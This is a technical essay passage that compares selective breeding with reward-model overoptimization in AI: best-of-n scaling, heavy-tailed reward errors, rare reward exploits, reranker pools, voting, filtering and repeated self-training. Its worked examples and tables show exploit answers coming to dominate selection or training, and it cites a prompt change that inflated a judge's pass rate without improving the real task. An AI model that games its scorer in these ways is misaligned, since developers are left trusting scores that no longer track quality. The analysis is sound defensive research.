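where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that this is exact if no two answers get the same score and an upper limit otherwise. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

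Normal theory gives almost exactly the linear part of this formula:

| Answers sampled | d | Winner's score lead, in standard deviations | Lead divided by d | Gain in quality at accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 | 2.13 |

The lead is about 1.3 times d throughout, so the breeder's gain is about 1.3 × accuracy × d standard deviations of quality. This matches the term a × d, with a equal to 1.3 times the accuracy. The ratio of the lead to d rises slightly, so normal theory has no equivalent of the term −bd², which bends the curve downwards. The fall in quality is therefore a departure from normal theory. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its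 scores are a poor guide.

In the formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Halving b would double both. If quality peaked at about 150 answers, halving b would move the peak to about 24 million, because n grows roughly as the exponential of d². A modest improvement in how a reward model scores extreme answers can therefore move the peak beyond any number of answers a developer could afford to generate. In the experiment, b fell steadily as the reward models got larger.

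More preference data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest gain each one achieved at any n. With error-free labels, this gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

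In their mathematical model, qualities are normally distributed and the selector learns about them only through comparisons. The number of candidates worth considering grows at a rate somewhere between the square root of the number of comparisons and the number of comparisons itself. Adding candidates beyond that point brings no further gain. It also does no harm, because the selector ranks candidates by expected quality. In real systems, the harm comes from ranking candidates by a score that no longer tracks expected quality.

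### Heavy tails and rare exploits

An answer can get a very high score because it is very good, because the reward model greatly overrates it, or both. If the model's errors are normally distributed, an extreme score most likely comes from both, so the answer is probably better than average. But very large errors are much more common when the distribution is heavy-tailed, so an extreme score then most likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality.

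*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors have tails lighter than an exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of answers above the threshold rises without limit.

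They also show that limiting the divergence during training does not give protection. A model that gives a tiny probability to answers with enormous scores can have a very high average score with almost no divergence from the original model.

Quality can also fall if a small share of answers exploit a weakness in the reward model. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 0.5 on ordinary answers, but one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that puts its score six standard deviations above average, although its quality is one standard deviation below average.

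| Answers sampled | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's quality without exploits | Winner's quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | −0.04 |

The quality of the selected answer peaks when choosing from about 80 answers, and by 1,000 it is no better than that of a random answer. Ordinary tests would barely detect the problem, because the exploits lower the reward model's accuracy only from 0.50 to about 0.485 and reduce the share of pairs it ranks correctly by about 0.1 percentage points.

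Training against a reward model magnifies such errors in a similar way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty λ on divergence from the original model. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), and the gain in true quality is the covariance between quality and that factor. An answer that the reward model overrates by 5 points gets an extra factor of e⁵, or about 148, when λ is 1, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.5. If score and quality are jointly normal, the gain is their covariance divided by λ, so it keeps growing as the penalty weakens. The same analysis found that best-of-n, with up to 10,000 answers, came close to the highest possible score at every level of divergence tested, so it is not necessarily a gentle form of optimization.

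Cochran proved that ranking on expected quality is optimal. In the example, expected quality is lower at a score of six than at a score of three, so the selector should prefer the answer that scores three. The selector could also apply a cut-off at the top of the scale instead of the bottom. With 1,000 answers, rejecting every answer that scores above five would raise the winner's quality from −0.04 to 1.62.

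To set such a ceiling, the developer needs expert marks for answers with extreme scores. Experts would have to mark about 3,000 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit. Among the winners of best-of-1,000, 63% are exploits, so marking three of them would give the same chance.

### How often quality falls at the top

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores of two reward models had heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the ones they found were too improbable to appear in any realistic amount of sampling.

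Normal-looking scores are only indirect evidence, because what matters is how quality changes with the score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure this directly. Let q(u) be the average quality of answers at percentile u of the scores for their prompt, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the best of n is then

**∫ q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du**.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest percentiles as n grows. At n = 64, about half the weight is on the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse with more answers only if q decreases somewhere, and that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than q.

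They also work out the effect of different errors when quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the score | Winner's quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the limit |
| Laplace, with tails that fall off exponentially | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but with a larger spread for bad answers | Can fall below the average |

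The last row matters because a reward model may well be less reliable on bad answers than on good ones. Extreme scores then come mostly from bad answers. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell with more sampling even though the score ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Real failures were rarer. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all involving the programming problems in MBPP+, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs was highest when choosing the best of two answers and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when choosing the best of 32. With Starling-7B, choosing the best of 32 was 16.5 points worse than choosing at random, although Kwa and colleagues had found nothing alarming in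 a Starling model's scores for chat answers. Gui and colleagues likewise found that the spread of the highest scores predicted failure poorly.

An unfamiliar input format may also cause such failures. In another test, the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it saw the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6.0 points by n = 256. When the question was masked but the usual format was kept, the drop was small and could have been chance, so the change of format probably caused part of the larger drop.

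A developer can protect against falling quality by limiting n. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to find combinations whose top-scoring answers were bad and choose a limit for each, then tested the limits on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six combinations they found and by 0.85 points on average across all 65. The quality of the top-scoring answers was a good predictor of where a limit would help. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was about as good, so a developer can treat low pairwise accuracy on a task as a warning.

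A test with 32 answers per prompt is weak evidence about selection from 1,000, because exploits as rare as one in 1,000 would hardly affect its results. Even if quality is still rising at the largest number of answers tested, it could fall soon after that.

### Rerankers and larger pools

Search engines usually retrieve documents with a fast method and then reorder the top results with a *reranker*, a slower model that typically reads the query and each document together. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, gave rerankers more and more documents, up to the whole collection. The best available rerankers improved the results at first, but made them worse beyond some number of documents. They often gave high scores to documents unrelated to the query.

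Later results are mixed. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker made little difference with 10 passages and worsened the results with 100. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026), ranking was best with 50 documents, and adding more, up to 300, brought in more noise than relevant material. But in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), results differed only slightly between 20 and 100 documents. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reranking the top 100 raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 49 to about 70.5 out of 100. The first stage there was a keyword search, which left much more room for improvement than the strong first stages Jacob and colleagues used.

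Quality can fall as the pool grows even if the reranker's errors aren't heavy-tailed, because many pipelines rank on the reranker's score alone. Suppose the first stage has an accuracy of 0.7, the reranker has an accuracy of 0.5, and all errors are normal and independent. Returning the first stage's top document out of 1,000 gives a quality 2.27 standard deviations above average. Letting the reranker choose from all 1,000 gives only 1.62, even without any exploits. The best weighted sum of both scores would give 2.43.

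This simpler explanation could account for some of the results. In *SciRet* (2026), a reranker trained on web searches lowered the share of relevant documents in the top five from 60% to 40% on a collection of 1,000 scientific documents, and to 37% on a collection of 5,000. The reranker was probably just worse than the first stage. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), gains levelled off or reversed beyond 30 or 40 documents, possibly because the reranker had to read them all in one very long input. The high scores for unrelated documents are better evidence of a problem in the tail, because a judge with modest normal errors would rarely make such mistakes.

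The best pool size also varies between queries. Huo (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, found that many queries have a best number of documents to rerank, beyond which results stall or get worse. Choosing that number in hindsight for each query improved results by more than 7% and used a fifth as many documents, though some of the improvement is probably luck. A predictor that a search engine could use in advance cut the number of documents by up to a factor of three but left the quality of the results about the same.

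### Voting among the winners

Even if quality doesn't fall, the choice of winner can still depend on luck when n is large. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics test. A small language model solved one problem 30% of the time. Picking the answer that a reward model scored highest raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% however many answers were sampled. Correct and incorrect answers had overlapping scores, so sampling more answers also produced more high-scoring wrong ones. Best-of-64 had a chance of success between 10% and 90% on about 175 of 500 problems.

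Their method draws thousands of small random groups of m answers from the N already sampled, finds the highest-scoring answer in each group, and returns the final answer that wins most often. This needs no further sampling or scoring. The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model.

The groups have to be much smaller than the full set. If the group size m equalled the number of answers N, the top-scoring answer would appear in about 63% of the groups and win each of those, so the method would return the same answer as best-of-n. With 1,000 answers and groups of 31, a single exploit appears in only about 3% of the groups, and the method can return it only if no other final answer wins more groups.

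The vote does not help if many overrated answers reach the same wrong conclusion. It also requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it would not work directly for essays. Some of the improvement probably comes simply from counting how often each answer occurs.

### When an earlier filter removes exploits

A developer who worries about exploits could add another judge to filter answers before they reach the one that exploits fool. In the earlier example, suppose the developer samples 1,600 answers and the filter passes the 16 it rates highest to the final judge. The 1,600 answers contain 1.6 exploits on average, and the final judge will pick an exploit if any reach it.

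| Procedure | Share of exploits that reach the final judge | Chance that an exploit wins |
|---|---|---|
| Final judge scores all 1,600 | 100% | 80% |
| Final judge scores 16 answers, no filter | not applicable | 1.6% |
| Filter with accuracy 0.5 that the exploit doesn't fool | 0.055% | 0.09% |
| Filter that passes 5% of exploits | 5% | 8% |
| Filter that the exploit fools completely | 100% | 80% |

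The filter with accuracy 0.5 removes nearly all the exploits without checking for them, because they are bad answers and it keeps only the top 1%. Increasing the pool to 16,000 answers while keeping 16 finalists lowers the chance that an exploit wins to about 0.03%.

If the exploit also fools the filter, a larger pool instead makes an exploit more likely to win. Each extra answer is another chance to produce one, and the filter passes them all. With 16,000 answers, an exploit is almost certain to win. Combining judges that share errors therefore works particularly badly when the pool is large.

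The results of Jacob and colleagues fit the first case. The reranker may give a high score to a document unrelated to the query, but the first stage usually ranks that document low, so a short list keeps it from reaching the reranker. Lengthening the list removes this protection. Running a few tests on programs before scoring them with a reward model might work the same way, unless programs can also pass the tests without being correct.

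In the table, a filter that rejects 95% of exploits still makes an exploit five times as likely to win as it would be in a sample of only 16 answers. The filter passes 5% of exploits but only 1% of all answers, so exploits make up a larger share of the finalists than of the original pool. To check for this, a developer can collect answers that fool the final judge and compare the share of them that passes the filter with the filter's overall pass rate.

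## What repeated selection does to qualities nobody scores

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so an exploit selected for one prompt is no more common in later answers. In breeding, by contrast, the selected animals become the parents of the next generation. If selection harms a trait that the breeder doesn't record, the offspring inherit the harm and the next round adds to it. Harm can build up in the same way when a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own selected answers.

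### The correlated response

Let Y be a quality that nobody scores, and suppose that its average changes in a straight line with the score X. The same steps that led to the gain formula then give

**change in Y = i × r_XY × σ_Y**,

where r_XY is the correlation between Y and the score. Unlike the accuracy of a useful score, this correlation may be negative. Breeders call the change a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, write it as i × h₁ × h₂ × r_g × σ_P2. Here h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r_g is their genetic correlation and σ_P2 is the spread of records for the unselected trait.

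Suppose a breeder keeps the top 5% of cattle on milk yield, treating both sexes alike. The heritability is 0.25 for milk yield and 0.03 for fertility, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. Each generation, milk yield rises by 2.06 × 0.5 = 1.03 genetic standard deviations and fertility falls by 0.41. After four generations at that rate, fertility has fallen by 1.6 genetic standard deviations.

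The breeder may see no sign of this in the selected cows. The correlation between two traits' records is

r_P = h₁h₂r_g + e₁e₂r_e,

where r_e is the correlation between environmental effects and each e is √(1 − h²). The genetic part is only −0.035 here, because fertility is so weakly inherited. If good feeding helps both traits a little, an environmental correlation of +0.04 cancels it. The selected cows then all give plenty of milk and conceive as easily as the rest, but their daughters are less fertile.

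The same formula applies to best-of-n. If an unscored quality correlates at −0.2 with the reward, the highest-reward answer of 16 is on average 0.35 standard deviations worse in that quality than a random answer. This average loss is the same for every prompt and does not build up.

### How one round changes the next

Selection also reduces the variation it works on, which breeders call the Bulmer effect, after M. G. Bulmer's analysis of 1971. Parents that all passed the same test resemble one another more than the whole herd does, so their families differ less. Half of the variation among offspring comes from differences between families, and half from the reshuffling of each parent's genes. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, apply this to predicted breeding values:

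new variance = ½ × (1 − k) × current variance + ½ × original variance.

As before, k = i(i − c) is the proportion of variance that selection removes, and it is 0.86 when the breeder keeps the top 5%. The variance settles at 1/(1 + k), or 54%, of its original value. Gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so it falls by 27% and then levels off. When breeders select on the animals' own records and heritability is 0.25, gain falls by only 14%, because the selected parents' lead is partly luck and they are less alike genetically.

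In *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) found from field data that a French breed of dairy sheep had lost about 13% of its genetic variance. They attribute 10% to the Bulmer effect and 3% to drift, the chance loss of variation in a limited population.

Selection on an index also makes its traits more negatively correlated, because an animal that is poor in one trait is selected only if it is very good in another. If breeders keep the top 5% of animals on the sum of two uncorrelated traits of equal value, measured perfectly, the traits correlate at −0.75 among the selected parents and at −0.27 among their offspring. With heritabilities of 0.25, the correlation among offspring is only −0.06. Itoh proves in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* that the change is always negative when two traits have equal weights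 and heritabilities.

Itoh also shows that selecting on one trait moves its genetic correlation with any other trait towards zero. But the covariance between the two traits shrinks in the same proportion as the variance of the selected one. Each extra litre of milk therefore still lowers fertility as much as before, and the breeder gets fewer extra litres per generation.

Index weights remain close to optimal after these changes. In the earlier example with heritabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the best weights were 2:1. After one generation of keeping the top 5% on that index, the best weights are about 1.85:1, and using the old ones reduces the gain by less than 0.1%. With either set of weights, the gain is 18% lower than in the first generation.

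Cut-offs go out of date faster. If a fixed cut-off passes the top fifth on a trait with a heritability of 0.25, it passes about 31% of the next generation and 41% of the one after. The breeder can reset each cut-off to pass the same share every generation, but the share that passes two cut-offs still shifts as the correlation between the scores changes. If two cut-offs each pass 32% of candidates, 10% pass both when the scores are uncorrelated, and about 7% when the correlation is −0.27.

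According to Finney, formulas that assume a normal distribution tend to overestimate later gains because the actual distributions are skewed. New combinations of genes and new environmental variation in each generation partly restore the normal shape. Finney also notes that the formulas stay accurate longest when selection is mild and heritability is low, but progress is slow under those conditions.

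The shrinking variance is probably a bigger problem than the departure from a normal curve. In the 2:1 example, a breeder who ignored the shrinkage would overestimate the second generation's gain by 22%. In Cochran's crop trial, a method that allowed for the lower variance but still assumed a normal curve gave a prediction only 1% too low.

Restricted indices also need updating. *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection* reports that such an index generally continued to hold a trait constant only if a single gene location affected it. Otherwise the breeder would probably need to keep re-estimating the covariances.

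### Side effects in livestock

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on the health and fertility of animals selected for production. Broiler chickens grew 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams a day in 1996. The table gives some of the review's comparisons.

| Measure | Selected for growth | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers dead by 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Broilers with a cartilage disorder of the leg | 47.5% | 1.2% |
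| Turkeys dead in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Defective eggs from broiler hens | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Boars with weak forelegs | 29.5% | 18.4% |

These comparisons vary in quality. The first two compare a 1991 commercial broiler with a line kept without selection since 1957, but the lines came from different populations. The hens with few defective eggs came from a line selected for low weight, so that gap reflects selection for both high and low weight. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured hens when mating, and breeders switched to artificial insemination, which allowed them to keep selecting for weight.

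Results for dairy cows were more mixed. In one experiment, Jerseys selected for milk took 110 days from calving to conceive, compared with 99 for unselected ones. An experiment with Holsteins found no difference in the trend.

Rauw and colleagues suggest that when selection directs more of an animal's limited resources to growth or milk, traits outside the breeding goal are the first to get less. They think broilers fared worst because breeders selected them hard, over short generations, and almost entirely for body weight. This fits the formula, though a comparison between species can't separate these three causes.

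The review also describes how culling can hide a side effect. Researchers studied how long sows took to farrow again after weaning a litter. Among sows with a recorded interval, selection for fast, lean growth had no clear genetic relationship with delays. But farmers had culled some sows before they could farrow again. When the researchers counted those sows as having long delays, the relationship became consistently unfavourable. A developer who checks unscored qualities only in answers that passed every filter could miss a problem in the same way.

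### Dairy fertility before and after it had a score

The best evidence on dairy cows comes from a herd that the University of Minnesota has kept without selection since 1964, alongside a line selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues compared the two in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (2019). Between 1964 and 2004, US Holsteins' annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. The selected line followed this national trend, but the unselected line, under the same management, did not change in either respect.

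National records are consistent with this. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) runs the official US evaluations. Its *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* (2017) reports that the time from calving to conception rose by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and attributes about three-quarters of that rise, or 28 days, to selection for yield.

US breeders had no official fertility score until 2003. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, people thought at the time that better management would make up for any genetic decline in fertility.

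Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, by a CDCB geneticist, describes the recovery. The national index, Net Merit, concentrated on production until 1994, when it added a score for how long cows stay productive, which indirectly favours fertile cows. The decline in fertility slowed in the mid-1990s and began to reverse in the early 2000s. Net Merit added a direct fertility score, daughter pregnancy rate, in 2003. Holsteins needed an average of 2.5 inseminations per conception in 2010 and 2.0 in 2020.

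The direct score can't explain why the decline stopped, because the daughters of bulls selected in 2003 did not calve until some years later. The score for productive life may have helped, and management did too. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that observed pregnancy rates have risen more than genetic merit since 2000. There was also no control line to show what would have happened without the new scores, so the recovery is weaker evidence for indexes than the decline is for correlated responses.

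The fertility score later needed correcting. The original formula assumed that farmers wait 50 days after calving before breeding a cow. Many now wait longer or vary the wait, and the evaluation wrongly counted some of the effects of these choices as genetic. This made the official genetic trend look flat or falling. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) shows an upward trend after a revision that accounts for each herd's own waiting period.

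Young bulls' ratings started too high and fell as more records arrived, because their most fertile daughters calve first and so supplied the earliest records. CDCB now waits until daughters are about 36 months old before using their records.

The revision changed the fertility rankings noticeably. Bulls' old and new ranks for daughter pregnancy rate correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, while their old and new ranks on the lifetime merit indexes correlated at more than 0.99. This is partly because daughter pregnancy rate has only 2.1% of the emphasis in Net Merit, as CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* reports.

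### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

A hen can also score well by harming her neighbours. In a shared cage, an aggressive hen may eat more and lay more while others lay less or die. Geneticists therefore divide the effect of her genes into a direct effect on her own record, D, and a social effect on each cage mate's record, S. In a cage of nine, each hen has eight cage mates, so the change in the average record is

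change in D + 8 × change in S.

Suppose selection on individual records raises D by 1 unit and lowers S by 0.15. The average hen then does 0.2 units worse, although the breeder chose the best layers every time. If the breeder houses sisters together and selects whole cages, the cage's average record includes both effects.

William Muir housed each sire's family of laying hens in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected whole families based on their survival and egg numbers. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. That was about the same rate as among unselected hens housed alone.

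That comparison lacks a line selected on individual records in the same cages. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with Japanese quail that comes closer. Researchers selected one line for direct effects on weight and another for direct and social effects together, with limited access to food. The line selected for direct effects gained no weight, and its mortality rose. The other line gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

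An AI developer who scores each agent in a team separately could make the same mistake. Scoring the team's joint result would count the harm one agent does to another's work, but it would make it harder to tell which agent deserves credit.

### Training on selected answers

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model until it reproduces the distribution of these winners exactly. If an answer from the original model scores below some level with probability F, an answer from the trained model does so with probability F¹⁶. After a second round, the probability is F²⁵⁶, the same as if the developer had chosen the best of 256 answers from the original model. Three rounds match choosing the best of 4,096 and use 48 samples per prompt.

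*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an artificial case with five possible answers, which can illustrate the danger. The answer with the highest score is an exploit with a true quality of 0.1, and the original model gives it 0.5% of the time. Applying the repeated-training rule to these figures gives:

| Rounds of training | Equivalent best-of-n | Share of exploits | Average true quality |
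|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 16 | 7.7% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 256 | 72% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4,096 | nearly 100% | 0.10 |

Best-of-16 without training would stay in the second row however long the developer used it, because it can return only answers that the original model samples, and that model rarely produces the exploit. Training makes the exploit common, so it appears far more often among the samples in the next round. In another version of the case, the highest-scoring answer is a worthless one that the model already gives half of the time. Best-of-16 then returns it almost every time even without training, so training can make the results only slightly worse.

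Repeated selection also changes qualities that nobody scores. A quality that correlates at −0.2 with a normally distributed reward falls by 0.35 standard deviations after one round and 0.73 after three. The spread of the answers' scores shrinks to 54% of the original after one round, 39% after two and 32% after three, so the gain in score drops from 1.77 standard deviations in the first round to 1.06 in the second and 0.80 in the third.

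A breeder selecting this hard on predicted breeding values could go on gaining about 77% as much per generation as in the first, because reshuffled genes supply new variation each time. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* mentions fruit-fly experiments from the 1970s in which suppressing part of this reshuffling reduced the long-term response. A model trained only on its own winners has no equivalent source of new variation. Real training doesn't copy the winners perfectly, and new prompts or a higher sampling temperature may restore some variety, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

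Training real models has produced side effects like those in livestock. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a medical experiment in which training on a weighted sum of criteria slightly raised rubric coverage but more than halved the marks on the physicians' separate criteria.

Such effects can also persist through instructions that a system reuses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a working system in which one change to the prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had added the judge's preferred vocabulary to the prompt. The system's precision in finding defects, which that pass rate did not measure, stayed the same.

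Reinforcement learning on several rewards follows a similar formula. With a penalty λ on divergence from the starting model and normally distributed rewards, an unscored quality changes by its covariance with the total reward, divided by λ. Covariances add, so one reward can offset the harm another does to a quality. Suppose admitting uncertainty has a covariance of +0.1 with a reward for correctness and −0.4 with a reward for a confident tone. With equal weights the total is −0.3, and the model learns to admit uncertainty less. Correctness would need more than four times the weight of tone to reverse this.

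### One reward at a time

Some developers train on one reward and then on another, much as breeders do in tandem selection. While the breeder works on one trait, the other is in effect unscored. Suppose milk yield and fertility are perfectly measured, have equal value and spread, and correlate at −0.5. One generation of selection on milk raises it by i standard deviations and lowers fertility by 0.5i. A generation of selection on fertility then does the reverse, leaving both traits 0.5i above where they began. Two generations of selection on an index of both would have raised each by 1.0i, without lowering either trait in either generation. These figures ignore the Bulmer effect.

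For two such traits with correlation ρ, an index gains √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as much as tandem selection, so its advantage disappears as ρ approaches 1.

The parallel with reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks. As described earlier, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ). Suppose the developer trains on reward R₁, then uses the result as the new starting model and trains on R₂. The two factors multiply to e^((R₁ + R₂)/λ), the same as training once on the sum. In theory the order of the rewards doesn't matter, though the model may perform poorly between phases.

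If the second phase instead penalises divergence from the original model, its ideal result depends only on R₂, so the first phase has no effect on it. Any improvement in R₁ then comes from optimising R₂. Actual training stops short of this ideal, so it probably loses only part of the first phase's improvement in R₁. A developer who has to train in phases can keep R₁ in the second phase at a lower weight.

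### Does an index or culling do less harm?

Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, simulated 20 cycles of selection on two traits with a genetic correlation of −0.5. In each cycle the breeder chose 50 parents from 5,000 plants. With an accuracy of 0.99, the correlation became 64% more unfavourable under index selection and 29% more unfavourable under culling. With an accuracy of 0.3, it became 17% more unfavourable under index selection and 9% under culling. The two methods produced similar gains, with index selection ahead by only 4% even at the highest accuracy.

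That result required using the best cut-offs and recalculating them every cycle. Compared with equal cut-offs on both traits, the index produced 10% more gain per unit of genetic diversity lost when the traits were equally important, and 310% more when one trait was five times as important as the other.

Both traits in the simulation had scores, so it says little directly about traits without them. The formula for a correlated response says more. If the average of an unscored quality Y depends on the scores as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, any method of selection changes it by

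β₁ × (average lead in x₁) + β₂ × (average lead in x₂).

If an index and a pair of cut-offs raise both scores by the same amounts, they therefore do the same harm to an unscored quality Y. With two equally important, uncorrelated scores and a tenth of candidates kept, the index raises the scores 10% more than culling by cut-offs. If Y correlates at −0.2 with each score, it falls by 0.50 standard deviations under the index and 0.45 under culling, also a 10% difference. Culling protects Y only by selecting less effectively, and a breeder could protect Y equally well with an index by keeping a few more animals.

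Culling may have an advantage over an index when harm appears only at extreme values, as with turkeys too heavy to mate, because an index accepts more candidates that are extreme in one trait and ordinary in another. In Batista and colleagues' simulation with an accuracy of 0.7, the genetic spread of one trait among the final parents was 2.69 under the index and 1.65 under culling, with similar averages. If mistakes go unnoticed only in very long answers, for example, cut-offs might let fewer of those answers through. A developer who already suspects this could protect users more directly by checking a sample of long answers for mistakes after each round of training.
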